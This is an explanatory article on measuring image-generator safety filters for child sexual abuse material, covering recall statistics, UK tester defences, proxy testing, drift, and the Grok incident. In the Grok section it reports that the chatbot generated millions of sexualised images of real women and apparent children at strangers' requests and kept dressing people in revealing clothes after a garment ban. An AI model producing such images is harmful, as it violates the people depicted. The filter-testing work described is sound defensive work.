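A filter that catches all 300 test cases could still miss about 1% of violating pictures, or 100 a year on a service that receives 10,000. If it misses one of the 300, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.6%. Both figures assume that the cases resemble real traffic and are independent, and 300 pictures from one prompt are closer to one independent case than to 300.

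The filter will disagree with the panel sometimes, as the panel's members do with one another. The brewery can compare each of its ten lawyers with the majority of the other nine, then compare the filter with the same majorities. The results might look like this:

| Agreement with the majority of nine lawyers | 300 clear portraits | 100 disputed portraits | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lawyer | 98% | 62% | 89% |
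| Filter | 92% | 80% | 89% |

Overall, the filter agrees with the panel as often as another lawyer would. But it is wrong about 24 clear portraits, compared with 6 for a typical lawyer, and a court would probably agree with the panel on those. The brewery should look at all 24 before releasing the filter. The filter's developers trained it to predict majority answers, so its better score on disputed portraits doesn't mean it is a better judge of age. If nearly all the portraits get the same answer, the brewery should compare kappas too.

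### The bar on holding test material

In Britain, a developer who tests whether an image generator will produce CSAM may commit an offence if it does. DIGIT reported in November 2025 that this liability kept developers from testing their models, so images could be removed only after somebody had created them.

That month the government proposed a defence for testers. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, presented it as covering tests for extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. It is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and it requires several steps:

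1. Ministers make regulations that create defences to listed offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children and possessing prohibited images.
2. The Secretary of State authorises a particular person or organisation to carry out tests.
3. The tester investigates whether a technology has been made or adapted for creating prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it to do so.

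The regulations can set fees, attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. The Act leaves the details, such as who may see the results and when testers must delete them, to the regulations or individual authorisations. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) named the IWF as a possible tester.

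Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to act, so DIGIT's report that the government had "approved" charities and technology firms as testers was premature. A company has no defence until the regulations exist and it holds an authorisation, so it should check both before testing anything.

The defence also has gaps for someone who builds filters. It seems to cover testing an image generator together with its output filter, because the test examines whether the product can create prohibited material. It is much harder to apply to a library of illegal images for measuring an upload filter's recall, because an upload filter doesn't create anything. The defence's list of offences also omits the new offence on people who are, or pretend to be, under 16, although ministers can add to the list.

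Another part of the Act gives companies a strong reason to keep test records. Since 29 June it has been an offence to make or supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images of people. Whether that was the intended use depends on how a reasonable person would view all the circumstances. A supplier has a defence if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. A record of filter tests, including the failures and what the company did about them, would be natural evidence of those steps.

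The United States doesn't seem to have an equivalent defence for testers. The defence for people who possess fewer than three images wouldn't cover a company that needs hundreds, and *Anderegg* doesn't cover a company's servers. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires providers to keep material they have reported to NCMEC for a year, and lets them keep it longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation. That purpose might cover testing a classifier, but the Act doesn't mention tests. Working with an organisation that is allowed to hold the images, as OpenAI did with NCMEC, is safer.

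### Harmless proxies

Companies without such a partner have to test each element separately on lawful pictures, using clothed portraits for apparent age and images of consenting adults for sexual content. If each check catches 95% of what it should, the two together will catch between 90% and 95% of pictures that meet both elements, depending on how much their misses overlap.

That range holds only if each check performs as well on the real material as it did in testing, and tests on harmless pictures cannot confirm this. Age software tested on portraits may rely on clothes, hairstyles and surroundings that are missing from an illegal image. A classifier for sexual content tested only on adults may do worse on images of children.

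The brewery could test the rest of the system much more thoroughly with a proxy, such as a filter for pictures in which someone who looks under 18 is holding a beer. This filter has the same structure as a CSAM filter, because both require two elements to apply to the same person, but anyone can look at its test pictures. If it flags a picture of a girl with lemonade beside her father with a pint, the code is combining labels from different people. The proxy can also reveal a mistyped threshold, a resizing step that blurs faces, or a check that covers only the largest face in a group picture.

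### The Grok images

A filter's first serious test may come from users after release. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could ask Grok's account to alter photographs that others had posted, and Grok replied publicly with the result. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

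Many of these requests came from strangers. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok hadn't written the original post.

Three groups estimated from samples what Grok was producing. The third was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

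| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | A Google model, then manual review of people it judged 18 or younger | Two AI models, then manual review of a selection | An AI tool and manual review |
| Result | 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger; 30 images showed girls or young women in minimal attire | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 65% were sexualised; 101 of these showed children |

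CCDH's 101 images are about 0.5% of its random sample of 20,000. Applying that rate to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period gives 23,338, the total in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The 95% interval for sampling error alone runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, so the sample was large enough to give a fairly good estimate.

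CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted photorealistic images of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. That is wider than the legal tests for CSAM, since an ordinary picture of a child in a swimsuit would count. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the images "at least 23,000" pieces of CSAM. The definition doesn't support that label, and 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum. A CCDH spokesperson, quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, more carefully described them as images that "appear to depict children".

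To estimate how many were illegal, somebody with authority to view the 101 images would have to assess them. If 20 had met a legal test, the scaled total would be about 4,600, with an interval from roughly 2,800 to 7,100. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its figures don't separate altered photographs of real people from invented ones, a difference that several laws depend on.

Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of that sample. Most of the period came before the surge, and the count covers fewer kinds of image. The count also depends on the Google model, because the manual review covered only people whom the model had judged to be 18 or younger. A separate manual check of 100 images supported the report's figures on clothing. But at a rate of 2%, those 100 would contain only about two apparent minors, too few to check the model's judgments of age. Bouchaud says the report makes no legal assessment.

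### How xAI and the authorities responded

Around 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This suggests the new rule worked more like a list of banned garments than a judgment of how sexual a picture looks. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app or website. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that pictures from deleted posts remained available at their direct URLs.

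Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked access to Grok and India ordered a review of it (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January (Common Sense Media, 2026), and the UK's data protection regulator also opened one (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*).

Decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and was still open at its last update, on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X, and the company then fixed the problem. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has made no findings on them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom may lack the power to address part of the problem, because the Online Safety Act doesn't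 cover every chatbot. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

Grok still had problems by October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people shown hadn't consented. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, while the European Commission continued to investigate X. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

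None of these proceedings appears to have produced a decision on whether particular Grok images met an appearance-based test, so filter builders so far have no new court labels for any of the millions of public images.

### Estimating what a live filter misses

Outside researchers could measure how common sexualised images were among those that Grok posted. They couldn't measure a filter's recall, because they didn't know how many violating images it had stopped. Researchers can also be denied access. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images on the platform.

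A company can measure both the precision and the recall of its filter. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that platforms should report both measures, because wrongful flags interfere with free expression and misses leave harmful content in place.

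Recall depends on the total number of violating items, which takes many reviews to estimate when violations are rare. Suppose a filter correctly blocks 850 pictures and passes a million, of which 150 violate the rule. A reviewer who checks 2,000 of the passed pictures at random will probably find none. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the company groups items by classifier score and checks a larger share of the groups where violations are likely. It might check 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures that scored just below the threshold and 1,000 of the remaining 990,000. If the first sample contains 10 violations, the company estimates 100 misses in that group. If the second sample contains none, estimated recall is 850 out of 950, or 89%.

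This estimate could be far too optimistic. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no violations in 1,000 low-scoring pictures is still consistent with a violation rate of 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 misses among 990,000. Recall could then be as low as 22%. Checking 30,000 low-scoring pictures and finding no violations would raise that lower limit to about 81%. User reports and a second classifier built differently can help find violations that the first classifier scores very low, though neither gives a random sample. Checking random pictures also exposes people's private images to reviewers, so a company should limit what reviewers see and how long it keeps the sample.

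### Drift

A filter that passes all these tests can become less accurate without anyone changing it. A new version of the generator may draw smoother skin or younger faces. People who have seen many fakes may also become slower to accept any picture as a photograph.

The brewery can tell these causes apart by keeping 300 portraits from its original test and showing them to a new panel every six months. If 62% of the first panel said a portrait looked real and only 48% of the new panel agree, viewers have probably changed, because the portrait hasn't. The company needs enough portraits and viewers to rule out chance, and it should keep the portraits out of the filter's training data. To measure the effect of a new generator, it can show the same panel a fresh set of portraits and check how well the filter predicts the answers.

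Small changes in the miss rate are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the company needs about 1,100 violating pictures from each version of the generator. For a harmless proxy, such as young-looking people holding beer, it can generate that many in an afternoon, but people still have to label them.

These measurements don't reflect changes in the law. In 2026, Britain began requiring services to have systems for taking down reported intimate images within 48 hours, unless the provider considers that the image doesn't qualify or that the report didn't come from the person shown or someone acting for them. It also brought in the offence on people who pretend to be under 16. A filter tested only on pictures could have had the same recall in January and December, yet been unable to apply the new offence because it can depend on a picture's title.
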